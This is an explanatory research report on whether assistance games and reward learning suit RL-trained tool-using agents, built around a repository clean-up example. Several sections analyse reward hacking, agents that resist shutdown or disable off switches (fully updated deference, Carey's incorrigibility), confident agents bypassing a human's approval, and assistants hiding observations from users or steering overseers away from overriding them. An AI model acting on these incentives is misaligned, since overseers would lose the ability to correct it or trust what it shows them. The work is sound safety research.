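# Whether to revive assistance-game and value-learning research for agents trained by reinforcement learning

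## The question and the ideas behind it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. One school within it, most active between about 2016 and 2020, held that designers should stop writing down a fixed goal for a machine, which should instead start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from them. Two overlapping bodies of work, on reward learning and assistance games, developed this idea. Reward learning covers any method that learns a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes, with higher scores for better ones) from human data such as demonstrations, comparisons or corrections. An assistance game is a two-player game in which a human and an assistant share one reward function that only the human knows.

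Many researchers set aside work on assistance games and value learning when large language models arrived. Since then, developers have begun to train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The models learn to carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and the reward usually depends on whether the end result passes a check. Does the older work deserve new funding for these agents, or do better checks, better training tasks and closer monitoring make it unnecessary in practice?

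### Training on outcomes

An outcome-trained agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, based on whether the end result passes a check. The running example is a programmer who tells such an agent to "clean up" a code repository, which holds a software project's files and their history.

Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, then fine-tune it on example prompts with good responses. The resulting network is a policy, the technical term for a rule that maps what an agent has seen to what it does next. Reinforcement learning then alters the policy. Nathan Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, describes the procedure as a short cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the network towards the correct answers,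 and repeating with the same data.

A verifier is a program, test suite, rubric or judge model that scores outcomes during training, and so determines what counts as correct. For code it is often a set of unit tests, which run the solution on known inputs and compare its outputs with the right ones. In the simplest case the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit. Developers may train a model on the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times.

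*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets out a basic update rule, REINFORCE, which subtracts a baseline from each attempt's reward and weights the change to the network by the difference. Suppose the agent attempts the clean-up eight times and passes the tests twice. If the baseline is the average reward, 0.25, each passing attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. The weight applies to the whole attempt. If a passing attempt also deleted a folder of half-finished experiments that no test touched, the update makes the deletion more likely along with everything else the agent did. Developers can add smaller rewards for progress at single steps, but someone has to define those as well.

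In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT, people compare or rate responses, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Its predictions serve as the reward. Lambert contrasts a request to explain opportunity cost, where the score depends on clarity and helpfulness, with a request for the sum of the primes below 20, where a program only has to check for 77.

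Zhang and colleagues stress a different contrast, the length of the task. In preference training an episode consists of one prompt and one response, and the policy maximises the expected score of that response, E[r(a)]. An agent sees only part of a changing world, acts, observes the result and acts again. Its policy maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the agent's action, R is the reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The two contrasts need not go together, since a model that answers a maths question in one go can also train against a verifier. Outcome-trained agents combine the long task with the checked result. Most have been through a good deal of RLHF too.

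Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. It is possible because a check never exactly matches the intention behind it. In the textbook example, which predates language models, a vacuum robot earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt, so it does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. An agent that earns reward for each compiler warning it removes from a repository could likewise add warnings and then remove them. Developers have two main defences. Environment hardening means repairing tasks, scorers and sandboxes (the sealed-off computers in which agents work) so that only doing the intended task earns a high score. Monitoring means watching an agent's actions or written reasoning, in training or in use, to detect unwanted behaviour.

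### Three ways of learning a goal from people

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which assumes that the observed person acts optimally. An agent using IRL would study how the programmer has tidied her code before. She deletes commented-out lines, renames vague variables, and has never touched the experiments folder. The agent would look for a reward function that makes this behaviour optimal. What it infers depends on its user model, the assumption, written or learned, about how a person's goal produces what the person says and does. The programmer may leave the folder alone because she values it or because she has forgotten that it exists, and her behaviour fits both explanations. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse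 Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that an imitator does not need to resolve this kind of ambiguity. Its algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, by the expert's own standard, even if it never recovers the expert's reward function. That result does not cover an agent that goes beyond anything the programmer has done.

Reward learning in general can use more than observations of someone at work. The programmer might compare two cleaned-up versions and pick one, or restore a file that the agent deleted, and a learning algorithm would fit a reward function to those choices. RLHF is by far the most widely used form of reward learning. No dataset contains the reward itself, so every such method needs an assumption about how the data relate to it. As *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out, RLHF assumes that people's labels reflect the true reward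 apart from random error, and IRL makes a similar assumption about behaviour. If the programmer only skims the two versions, she will tend to pick the one that looks tidier, and the learned function will reward looking tidy.

An assistance game puts the person inside the problem. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from two flaws in plain IRL. A robot that watches someone fetch a morning coffee and adopts the reward function it infers will fetch coffee for itself. And IRL takes the person to be acting as if nobody were watching, which rules out teaching. In their game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a chance draw fixes the starting state and a parameter θ that stands for the human's goal. The human sees θ and the robot does not. At each step both act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the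 same reward. Together they maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ],

with aᴴ for the human's action and aᴿ for the robot's. Next to the agent's objective above, two things are new: the human acts too, and the reward depends on a hidden goal, one that determines the reward in training but that the assistant is not shown. For the repository, θ might settle whether the experiments folder is rubbish or the basis of next week's demonstration. "Clean up" is then one move in the game and a piece of evidence about θ. The agent can ask a question, or move the folder to an archive and see whether the programmer objects.

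An example with invented numbers shows why the agent would ask. Reward uncertainty is an agent's probability distribution over what the true reward function is. Suppose the agent puts 90% on the folder being rubbish and 10% on the programmer needing it. Deleting rubbish is worth 1, deleting needed work is worth −20, and leaving the folder alone is worth 0. Deletion has an expected value of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so the agent leaves the folder alone. If it could find out first, it would delete the folder only if it were rubbish, for an expected value of 0.9. The value of information is the expected gain in reward from learning something before acting. Here it is 0.9, so a question is worth asking if asking it lowers the expected reward by less than that. An agent certain that the folder is rubbish expects to gain nothing by asking, so it never asks. The same reasoning can favour deference, which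 means leaving a decision, including the decision to stop, to the human. *The Off-Switch Game*, a later paper from the same group, applied it to an agent that a human may want to switch off.

The human also has reason to behave differently, because the best demonstration can be one that an expert working alone would not give. In a small example from the CIRL paper, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips, she would make two paperclips when working alone. A robot that starts by giving every value of θ equal probability, and treats her choice as expert behaviour, will infer that she probably likes paperclips a good deal and make 90, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but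 a robot that interprets the signal correctly will make 50 of each, worth 50.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the best joint behaviour can depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. This reduces the two-player game to a planning problem for a single decision-maker, which is much easier to solve than the general two-player case. But problems of this type are still hard, and the number of states in this one is the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible goals. Researchers now use "assistance game" and "CIRL" almost interchangeably, although Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained in an interview with Daniel Filan that, strictly speaking, CIRL is the simplest kind of assistance game, and other kinds can involve several people or goals that change.

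### How the agenda rose and stalled

IRL dates from around 2000 and for its first decade and a half was mainly a way to teach robots skills that were hard to write a reward for. Fern and colleagues described an assistant with a hidden-goal model of its user in 2014, and the 2016 CIRL paper turned the idea into a proposal about AI safety. Russell presented it to a general audience in *Human Compatible* (2019), which gives developers three principles: a machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, the machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

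Christiano and colleagues had published an alternative in 2017, reinforcement learning from human preferences, and from 2022 it became a standard step in making language models follow instructions. It needed ratings of finished answers, which companies could buy in bulk, but no model of how a person would react to each of an assistant's actions. Assistance games offered little competition. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) write in *AssistanceZero* that the field largely dismissed them for complex settings because deciding well under uncertainty about the reward is computationally intractable in general, and because training requires a user model good enough to predict real people's responses. Earlier assistance-game experiments had mostly used small grid worlds with about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

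The shift to training on outcomes came in late 2024. OpenAI released o1 that September, DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025, and the rest of the industry soon made reinforcement learning against verifiers a central part of training. Models that also used tools came next, including the agents discussed in this report. Some work on assistance games continued. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for a Minecraft building game with far more goals than earlier studies had attempted. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, describe the learning algorithms in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* as the first provably efficient ones for assistance games that the two players repeat many times.

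### What "reviving" could mean

People who call for a revival and people who dismiss the idea often have different projects in mind. There are at least four such projects, and a result that supports one may be irrelevant to the others.

The least demanding use of assistance games is diagnosis, which doesn't require anyone to train agents differently. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool for studying how people express goals to machines and where that goes wrong. He did not claim that building them into the systems of the time would reduce existential risk, because the methods then available for tracking uncertainty about objectives were too weak for systems capable enough to pose a threat. He therefore concluded that researchers should invest heavily in uncertainty estimation. As a diagnostic tool, the theory is worthwhile if it predicts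 failures that engineers would not otherwise expect.

Training in assistance games is a much bigger commitment. Developers would draw a hidden goal for each episode, let a simulated or real user act on it, and reward the agent according to that goal. This is closer to current practice than it sounds. Laidlaw and colleagues note that in a coding task the hidden goal could be the set of tests that a solution has to pass, and an agent in ordinary training often cannot see those tests either. One could describe such training as an assistance game in which the human's only move is to give the prompt. It lacks a person who is still there to answer, and prompts that leave the goal open, so that the same "clean up" has different right answers in different episodes. Researchers would need to run experiments to find out whether adding these things produces better assistants.

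A developer could also leave training alone and have the agent reason about reward uncertainty at run time. Before deleting a folder, for example, the agent would list what the programmer might have meant, estimate how bad a mistake would be under each reading, and then act or ask. The test is whether the agent asks when an answer would change what it does.

Some tasks have no verifier. Unit tests can show that a repository still works, but not that a newcomer would find it well organised. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* responds to the complaint that reinforcement learning is outdated with the example of chess, where imitation can combine the best of human play, but a program needs something like a reward to maximise if it is to invent new strategies and far surpass human players. If the same is true of open-ended work, someone has to supply the reward and know how far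 to trust it. David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed in *The Era of Experience* that user feedback could adjust the reward function as an agent learns. The reply *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that this plan will not work because it solves neither specification gaming (another name for reward hacking) nor goal misgeneralization, in which a network learns a goal that fits the training tasks but differs from the intended one elsewhere. These problems are a reason to study reward learning more, and equally a reason to doubt that a learned reward would be enough.

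### The case for leaving it alone

The opposing view accepts that written goals fail but denies that the remedy is a theory of uncertain goals. Engineers seldom get a specification right the first time, so they test it, repair it and monitor the product. On this view, the lost experiments folder is an ordinary bug. Engineers could add a check that compares the folder before and after, remove deletions from the agent's scope (the set of actions and resources it has authority to use) unless the programmer approves them, and have a monitor halt the session if these measures miss something. An auditor can inspect such measures much more easily than a probability distribution over human goals inside a large network, which also depends on a user model that may be wrong without anyone noticing. Language models have also learned a great deal about what people usually mean by "clean up", which the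 robots of 2016 had not, so much of the uncertainty the theory was meant to handle may already be gone.

The leading laboratories now work roughly this way. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes pausing an internal model whose failures its tests had missed. It turned those failures into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that tracks whole sessions, then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its accompanying guidelines, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, include cleaning up training data, tuning graders to penalise exploits, and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically.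 That November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described layers of protection and a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. None of these measures requires an agent to maintain a probability distribution over its user's goals.

Another argument concerns the size of the danger. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah told Robert Wiblin in a June 2026 interview that developers run reinforcement learning over a week at most. He expects models trained this way to grab short-term reward, and thinks ambitious long-term goals are a much less natural result. Better scorers and monitors can find that kind of reward-grabbing. Proponents of the reward-learning agenda also concede that it does not help with inner alignment, the question of whether a trained network pursues the goal that its reward expresses. A perfect reward function could still produce an agent that pursues something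 else.

The weakness of this sort of repair is that it starts only after a failure, so it works only as long as failures are visible and someone can undo them. OpenAI itself says that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, which is why it pairs them with limited release and the power to pause.

### What would count as evidence

Reward hacking alone is weak evidence for a revival, because developers can respond to a faulty scorer by improving it. Stronger evidence would be failures in which the agent passed the check and the check measured what its designers intended, but the user wanted something else. If such failures persist after developers have hardened their environments, the problem lies in the goal itself. To justify a revival, an agent trained in assistance games would have to outperform an ordinary outcome-trained agent that has the same computing budget and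 a plain instruction to ask when unsure. The comparison would need real people, since a simulated user shares its designers' assumptions. A learned reward would have to keep agreeing with people's considered judgement after an agent has optimised hard against it. Proofs can show which assumptions make an agent ask or defer, but not whether a trained network meets them.

The case against reviving the older research is stronger if hacking rates fall after hardening and stay low with more capable models and unfamiliar tasks. It also depends on monitors stopping the remaining failures before they do damage, without so many false alarms that users switch them off. A laboratory's report on its own monitors is weaker evidence than it seems, because the failures that matter most are the ones no monitor caught. Cases where agents break a clear prohibition that they understood also count against goal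 uncertainty as the remedy. If the programmer wrote "do not touch the experiments folder" and the agent deleted it anyway, asking a clarifying question would have told the agent nothing new.

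## Theory: when uncertainty about the goal makes an agent defer

The claim that an agent unsure of its goal will leave decisions to a person comes from a handful of proofs about idealised agents, which always choose the option with the highest expected reward given their beliefs. The proofs don't show whether trained networks behave this way. They give the exact conditions under which deferring maximises expected reward, and most objections to them remove one of those conditions.

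### The assistance game in formal terms

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game by a list of components:

⟨ S, Aᴴ, Aᴿ, T, Θ, R, P₀, γ ⟩

S is the set of world states (for example, every possible condition of the repository). Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot, and T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. Θ is the set of possible goals, and P₀ is the probability distribution over the starting state and the human's goal θ. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. R and γ are the shared reward and the discount factor from the earlier formula.

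The human can choose actions based on θ and everything that has happened so far, while the robot can use only what has happened. The proofs concern the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward, which the two could achieve if they agreed on how to read each other's actions before the human learned θ. Real users and assistants have made no such agreement, so, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn, finding the optimal pair is not the same as solving the game in practice.

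Computation was an early obstacle. When the game is reduced to a problem for a single planner, the planner must choose, at every step, a rule that gives a human action for each possible goal. With five human actions and ten goals, there are 5¹⁰ such rules, nearly ten million. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the human has full information. The same change let them relax the assumption that the human acts rationally.

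### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models deference as a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

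Let π(U) be the probability that she lets an action of value U go ahead. Waiting is worth E[π(U)·U], and the robot's incentive to wait is the difference between that and its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{ E[U], 0 }

A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and blocks it otherwise. Compared with acting at once, waiting then avoids all the bad outcomes. Compared with stopping, it keeps all the good ones. The incentive is the smaller of these two gains:

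Δ = min{ P(U < 0)·E[−U | U < 0], P(U > 0)·E[U | U > 0] }

Neither term can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting. It strictly gains if it gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, even if one of these probabilities is very small.

Suppose the clean-up agent proposes to reorganise the whole repository, which is worth +10 to the programmer with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and stopping yields 0. If she is a perfect judge, deferring yields 6 on average, because she approves the reorganisation if it is good and blocks it if it is bad.

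The result depends on her decision carrying information about U. If lightning, or a person pressing buttons at random, decided whether the robot went ahead, the value of waiting would be a weighted average of the values of acting and stopping, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore model the human as a player with a goal, whose decisions the robot can learn from, rather than as a source of random interruptions.

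### A judge who makes mistakes

Now let the programmer err with probability e, blocking a good reorganisation or allowing a bad one equally often. Deferring yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e,

which beats stopping as long as e is below 3/7, or about 43%. An agent this uncertain should consult a judge who is only slightly better than a coin toss.

A single error rate is a simplification, because people tend to be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a "noisily rational" human, who allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. At β = 5 she would block the +10 reorganisation about 12% of the time but allow the −20 one less than 2% of the time, and deferring to her would be worth about 5.1. They also proved that if the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance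 σ², then

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C),

where π′ is how steeply her approval rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and a discriminating judge raise the incentive to defer. A strong prior opinion, combined with a high chance that she will overrule it, lowers the incentive.

In the limiting case, where the agent is sure of U, it will defer only to a perfectly rational human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and other kinds of human irrationality, and also finds that an agent has less reason to defer when it is confident and knows the human to be irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a penalty for asking the human, and likewise finds that deferring is never optimal if the human is fallible and the agent has no uncertainty. With any such penalty,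 an agent that is sure of U has no reason to consult even a perfectly rational human, since it gains nothing from her answer.

### Fully updated deference

Suppose the agent has watched the programmer for several months and now gives the +10 outcome a probability of 0.99. Acting yields 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7. Deferring yields 9.9 − 10.1e, which is higher only if her error rate e is below about 2%. Suppose she misjudges one proposal in twenty. When the agent was 60% confident, deferring to her yielded 5.3, compared with 0 for stopping. At 99%, deferring yields about 9.4, which is less than acting, so the agent goes ahead without her. It lost its reason to defer because it learned from her, as its designers intended.

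Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call the general problem "fully updated deference". *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a 2022 blog post, sets out the argument that an agent facing shutdown has a better option than obeying or acting on its current guess. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley.) The agent can refuse to shut down, keep collecting evidence about what people want, and then act on what it has learned. Because a capable agent can foresee this, it may resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

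In the repository example, suppose the agent is 60% confident and the programmer is wrong 10% of the time, so that deferring is worth 4.6. If the agent could instead bypass her, study her old messages and reach the right answer 98% of the time without any penalty, that would be worth more, at 5.72. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that the human's decision is the only source of information about the goal in their game, and that an agent with another source might disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

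None of this would matter if the agent were certain to learn the right goal, but it could learn everything its design allows and still end up with a wrong one. The blog post gives the example of an AI built to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Asking people questions would remove its uncertainty about the colour, but it would still aim to fill the universe with paperclips.

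*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) formalizes the problem. A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down. In the paper's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot then values the risky action at 2 or 54, which is more than the safe action whatever θ is, so no evidence about θ can change its choice. The fault coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which produces an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, while the human could never have gained more than 2. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the robot is certain about the part of its reward that is wrong and so has no incentive to comply.

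Carey then tried three repairs. If the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an expected value of 0.9. But the loss returns if the robot can avoid the one state in which the button works. A large reward for shutting down makes the correctly built robot shut down too, so nobody gains anything. A reward that exactly compensates the robot for shutting down works only if avoiding the button leaves it worse off, so the robot will dismantle the button for parts if it gains even slightly by doing so.

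### Replies to the objection

One reply is that an agent doesn't need to defer if it is confident and right. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the car to offer the child an off switch. If the clean-up agent's 99% confidence is accurate, the programmer does better on average when the agent ignores a judge who errs 5% of the time.

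Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, accepts that this is rational from the agent's point of view. In his example, an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel, which it believes is worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user, with all values equally likely. Booking is worth 40 on average and asking a perfectly reliable user is worth 40.5, so asking is the worse choice if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading. For any error rate above zero, he notes, a sufficiently confident assistant will prefer not to ask. The off-switch game was attractive because nobody knows how to write down the right reward function, and the game seemed to make errors in it survivable. Neth objects that once human signals can mislead, safety depends on the agent's prior, its initial probabilities over human preferences, and the right prior is presumably just as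 hard to write down. Someone watching the agent refuse to stop cannot tell whether its confidence is well founded.

The size of the possible loss also matters. If the bad outcome is −2,000 instead of −20 and the agent is still 99% confident, acting is worth −10.1, and deferring beats stopping as long as the programmer errs less than about a third of the time. So a confident agent still consults people before risking a disaster, provided it recognises that the outcome would be disastrous. This applies to many irreversible actions, but not to Carey's robot, which mistakes the ruinous outcome for the best one available.

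Russell replied to the objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky, printed in the 2022 blog post. He rejected the complaint that a method for learning values just moves the difficulty up a level, arguing that writing an algorithm that finds square roots, and proving it correct, is real progress over guessing the root of a huge number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves, and so worth having for building an AI that nobody would need to stop, but he denied that it helps with stopping an AI whose rule is wrong. Russell also maintained that an agent which starts from a weak prior and updates it gradually would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. They disagree mainly about whether the prior would include the true goal. If it does, and the evidence can single that goal out, Russell's agent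 converges on it, but Yudkowsky expects the prior to leave it out.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that deliberately keeping an agent uncertain makes it less useful. The agent produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants, and excess uncertainty reduces that value faster when the agent has more actions to choose from. Carey adds that the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, but exact reasoning over all possible worlds and goals is intractable. Designers would have to use approximations, any of which might contain the critical mistake.

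*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an agent that only watches a person can remain uncertain about her goal even when she never errs, because her action may be optimal under more than one goal. Suppose leaving the experiments folder alone is the only sensible choice if the programmer needs it, and one of two equally good choices if she does not care. An agent that starts out 50% confident that she needs the folder and sees her leave it alone can become only 67% confident. The remaining doubt is a reason to ask her something more informative. But that doubt gives no protection if the agent expects no further evidence, because an agent that cannot learn more about its reward acts exactly as if the average of the possible rewards were its fixed goal.

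Uncertainty about facts, like uncertainty about goals, can give an agent a reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote that a robot which knew the human's goal perfectly might still need an off switch, because the human may know something about the world that the robot does not. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) builds on a similar distinction. An agent that treats both its goal and its own competence as settled sees no corrective value in being overridden, so it gains from any reduction in people's readiness to override it. Even a correctly specified concern for human welfare would only forbid it to harm people, and it could still manage the few who hold the override so that they never use it. An agent uncertain of its goal has the opposite incentive, under the usual conditions on calibration and human rationality. An agent sure of its goal but not of its own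 judgement also has a reason to keep the override working.

### When neither side sees everything

The original off-switch game gives the human all the relevant information. A real programmer rarely has that much. Her agent may have read thousands of files and run hundreds of commands, while she sees a short summary. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see only part of the situation and finds that even an agent assisting a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by not deferring.

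Their main example happens to involve deleting files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent has code that works on only one of the two versions, again with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. Not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
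| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for approval, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The pair earns 1 on average. They do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. When the agent waits, the user can infer that the code is modern, so she can approve it on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0. The average rises to 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well. The agent then acts without asking her half the time, even though it shares her interests by construction and she never makes a mistake.

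The agent can safely leave every decision to the human if it knows nothing relevant that she doesn't, and it never needs to wait for her if her information adds nothing to its own. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues constructed games in which, counterintuitively, giving the human more information, or the agent less, makes the agent defer less often. Limited communication can have the same effect. Full communication removes the problem. If the agent could tell the user which code it had, she could decide every case herself, and the pair would average 2. This favours having a coding agent show the complete list of changes before they take effect, rather than add a line or two to a summary. However, the model covers only a single decision and ignores the demands on the human's attention, and a complete list of changes can take hours to read.

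An assistant can also manipulate information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) identifies three incentives to interfere with what the human sees, even for an assistant that shares her goal. First, the assistant can interfere to signal its private information, though this destroys other information. Second, it can interfere to learn her preferences when she decides only by immediate reward. For instance, it might hide the dates in a list of files to find out whether she chooses by size. This second incentive disappears if she plays optimally or has a separate channel for stating her preferences. Third, if she decides irrationally, interference can improve the outcome, for example by hiding harmless warnings that would alarm her into bad decisions. A monitoring team would have trouble telling such an assistant from a deceptive one, since both conceal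 things from the user.

### Whether the agent values information

The off-switch result rests on a theorem I. J. Good proved in 1967, which says that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Neth points out that the theorem holds only for agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update by conditionalisation, the standard Bayesian rule. Designers might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, or one that doesn't assign exact probabilities to things it knows little about. By their own standards, both kinds of agent sometimes do better to avoid evidence. For the worst-case agent, this is because the evidence might mislead it. Exact conditionalisation is also computationally intractable, and an agent that gives any probability to updating wrongly will face some situation in which it should turn down free information.

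Even an agent that always welcomes information may not defer. When Neth sets the chance of a misleading answer at 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40 to the hotel assistant, while listening and then deciding for itself is worth exactly 40, because it will book no matter what the user says. The theorem guarantees that the agent will ask, but not that it will accept the answer. A developer who evaluates the clean-up agent by counting how often it asks would miss the cases where it asks and then deletes the folder anyway.

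A single exception is enough to defeat the hope of provably beneficial AI, which is Neth's target. He also doubts that exceptions would be rare, since people often misreport what they want, even to themselves, but he doesn't estimate how often an agent would refuse to defer. Even without a guarantee, an agent that nearly always defers may be good enough when its actions can be undone, such as deleting a folder that a backup can restore, but the lack of a guarantee is a serious gap when an action can't be reversed.

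### Preference and permission

All these models treat a person's yes or no as evidence about what she wants. In ordinary life, her answer often also gives or refuses permission. A colleague may be certain that the programmer would agree to delete the folder and still have no authority to delete it. If the programmer says no, that settles the matter, even if she is wrong about her own interests.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, makes authority of this kind central to a theory of AI assistants. A mandate is a person's authorisation for an agent to do certain things on her behalf, and this person, the principal, can revoke it. An assistant cannot directly observe the principal's condition, such as how busy or worried she is, so it has to estimate it. Its authority comes from her decision to grant it, not from these estimates. A capable assistant that is correct at each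 step can therefore still fail by drifting outside what she authorised. Ferreira also distinguishes the power to revoke a mandate from the power to shut an agent down. Different parties may hold these powers, as when a vendor operates an agent for a customer.

In the repository example, the agent at 99% confidence stopped consulting a programmer who erred more than 2% of the time. Suppose its beliefs stay the same, but it may no longer reorganise anything without her approval. It must then choose between stopping, worth 0, and asking, worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it asks unless she is wrong more than about 98% of the time.

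A defender of assistance games could reply that people care about being asked, so the reward function should include a penalty for acting without permission. If the programmer errs 5% of the time, a penalty of just over 0.3 would make the 99% agent ask. But the agent would have to estimate that penalty too, and it would still act without permission if it expected a large enough benefit, even if it had misjudged that benefit, like Carey's faulty robot.

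A mandate needs enforcement that does not depend on the agent's own estimates. Carey proposed a similar approach to shutdown, in which a small, verified module can override the rest of the system and the agent has no incentive to remove it. File permissions that the agent cannot change would enforce the mandate for the experiments folder. Ferreira presents the framework without experiments, so it gives no evidence that agents organised around mandates behave better.

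Mandates also need interpretation. "Clean up" plainly authorises some changes to the repository, but it is unclear whether that includes the experiments folder. An agent can estimate what the programmer probably meant and use the assistance-game calculation to determine when that estimate is too weak to act on. If it then asks and she says yes, she also gives it permission to delete the folder, which it would not have had without her answer, however confident it was.

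## Theory: whether a goal can be inferred from behaviour

The calculations about deference started from given probabilities, such as a 60% chance that reorganising the repository would help. A real assistant would have to estimate these probabilities from what the programmer says and does. This is difficult because many different goals fit the same behaviour (identifiability), and because the assistant needs a user model to interpret her behaviour and that model will be partly wrong (misspecification).

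### Many goals, one behaviour

Some ambiguity about goals is harmless. If every reward doubles, the programmer still ranks outcomes in the same order. Other ambiguity disappears with more observation, since an assistant that watched a perfectly rational programmer in enough different situations could work out what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the ambiguity that arises when the assistant doesn't know how rational the programmer is, which more observation can't remove.

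Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, habits and biases. The assistant sees only the policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it. They assume the assistant already knows the policy perfectly, so it can predict everything she will do and has nothing left to learn by watching her.

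Suppose she always deletes commented-out lines and always keeps the experiments folder. Two reward functions fit this behaviour:

| Choice | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the commented-out lines | 1 | −1 |
| Keep the commented-out lines | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the experiments folder | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the experiments folder | 1 | −1 |

Suppose a programmer deletes dead code and keeps a folder. She may have reward function A and always pick the option with the highest reward. She would behave in exactly the same way if she had reward function B and always picked the option with the lowest reward, or if she cared about nothing and acted purely from habit. An assistant that maximises A will copy her, while one that maximises B will keep the dead code and delete the folder.

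Nobody would believe in reward B, but some rival explanations are believable, such as that she may have forgotten the folder. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. They then apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the assistant does, its loss under at least one of the remaining reward functions is at least half the largest possible loss.

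### Why simplicity does not help

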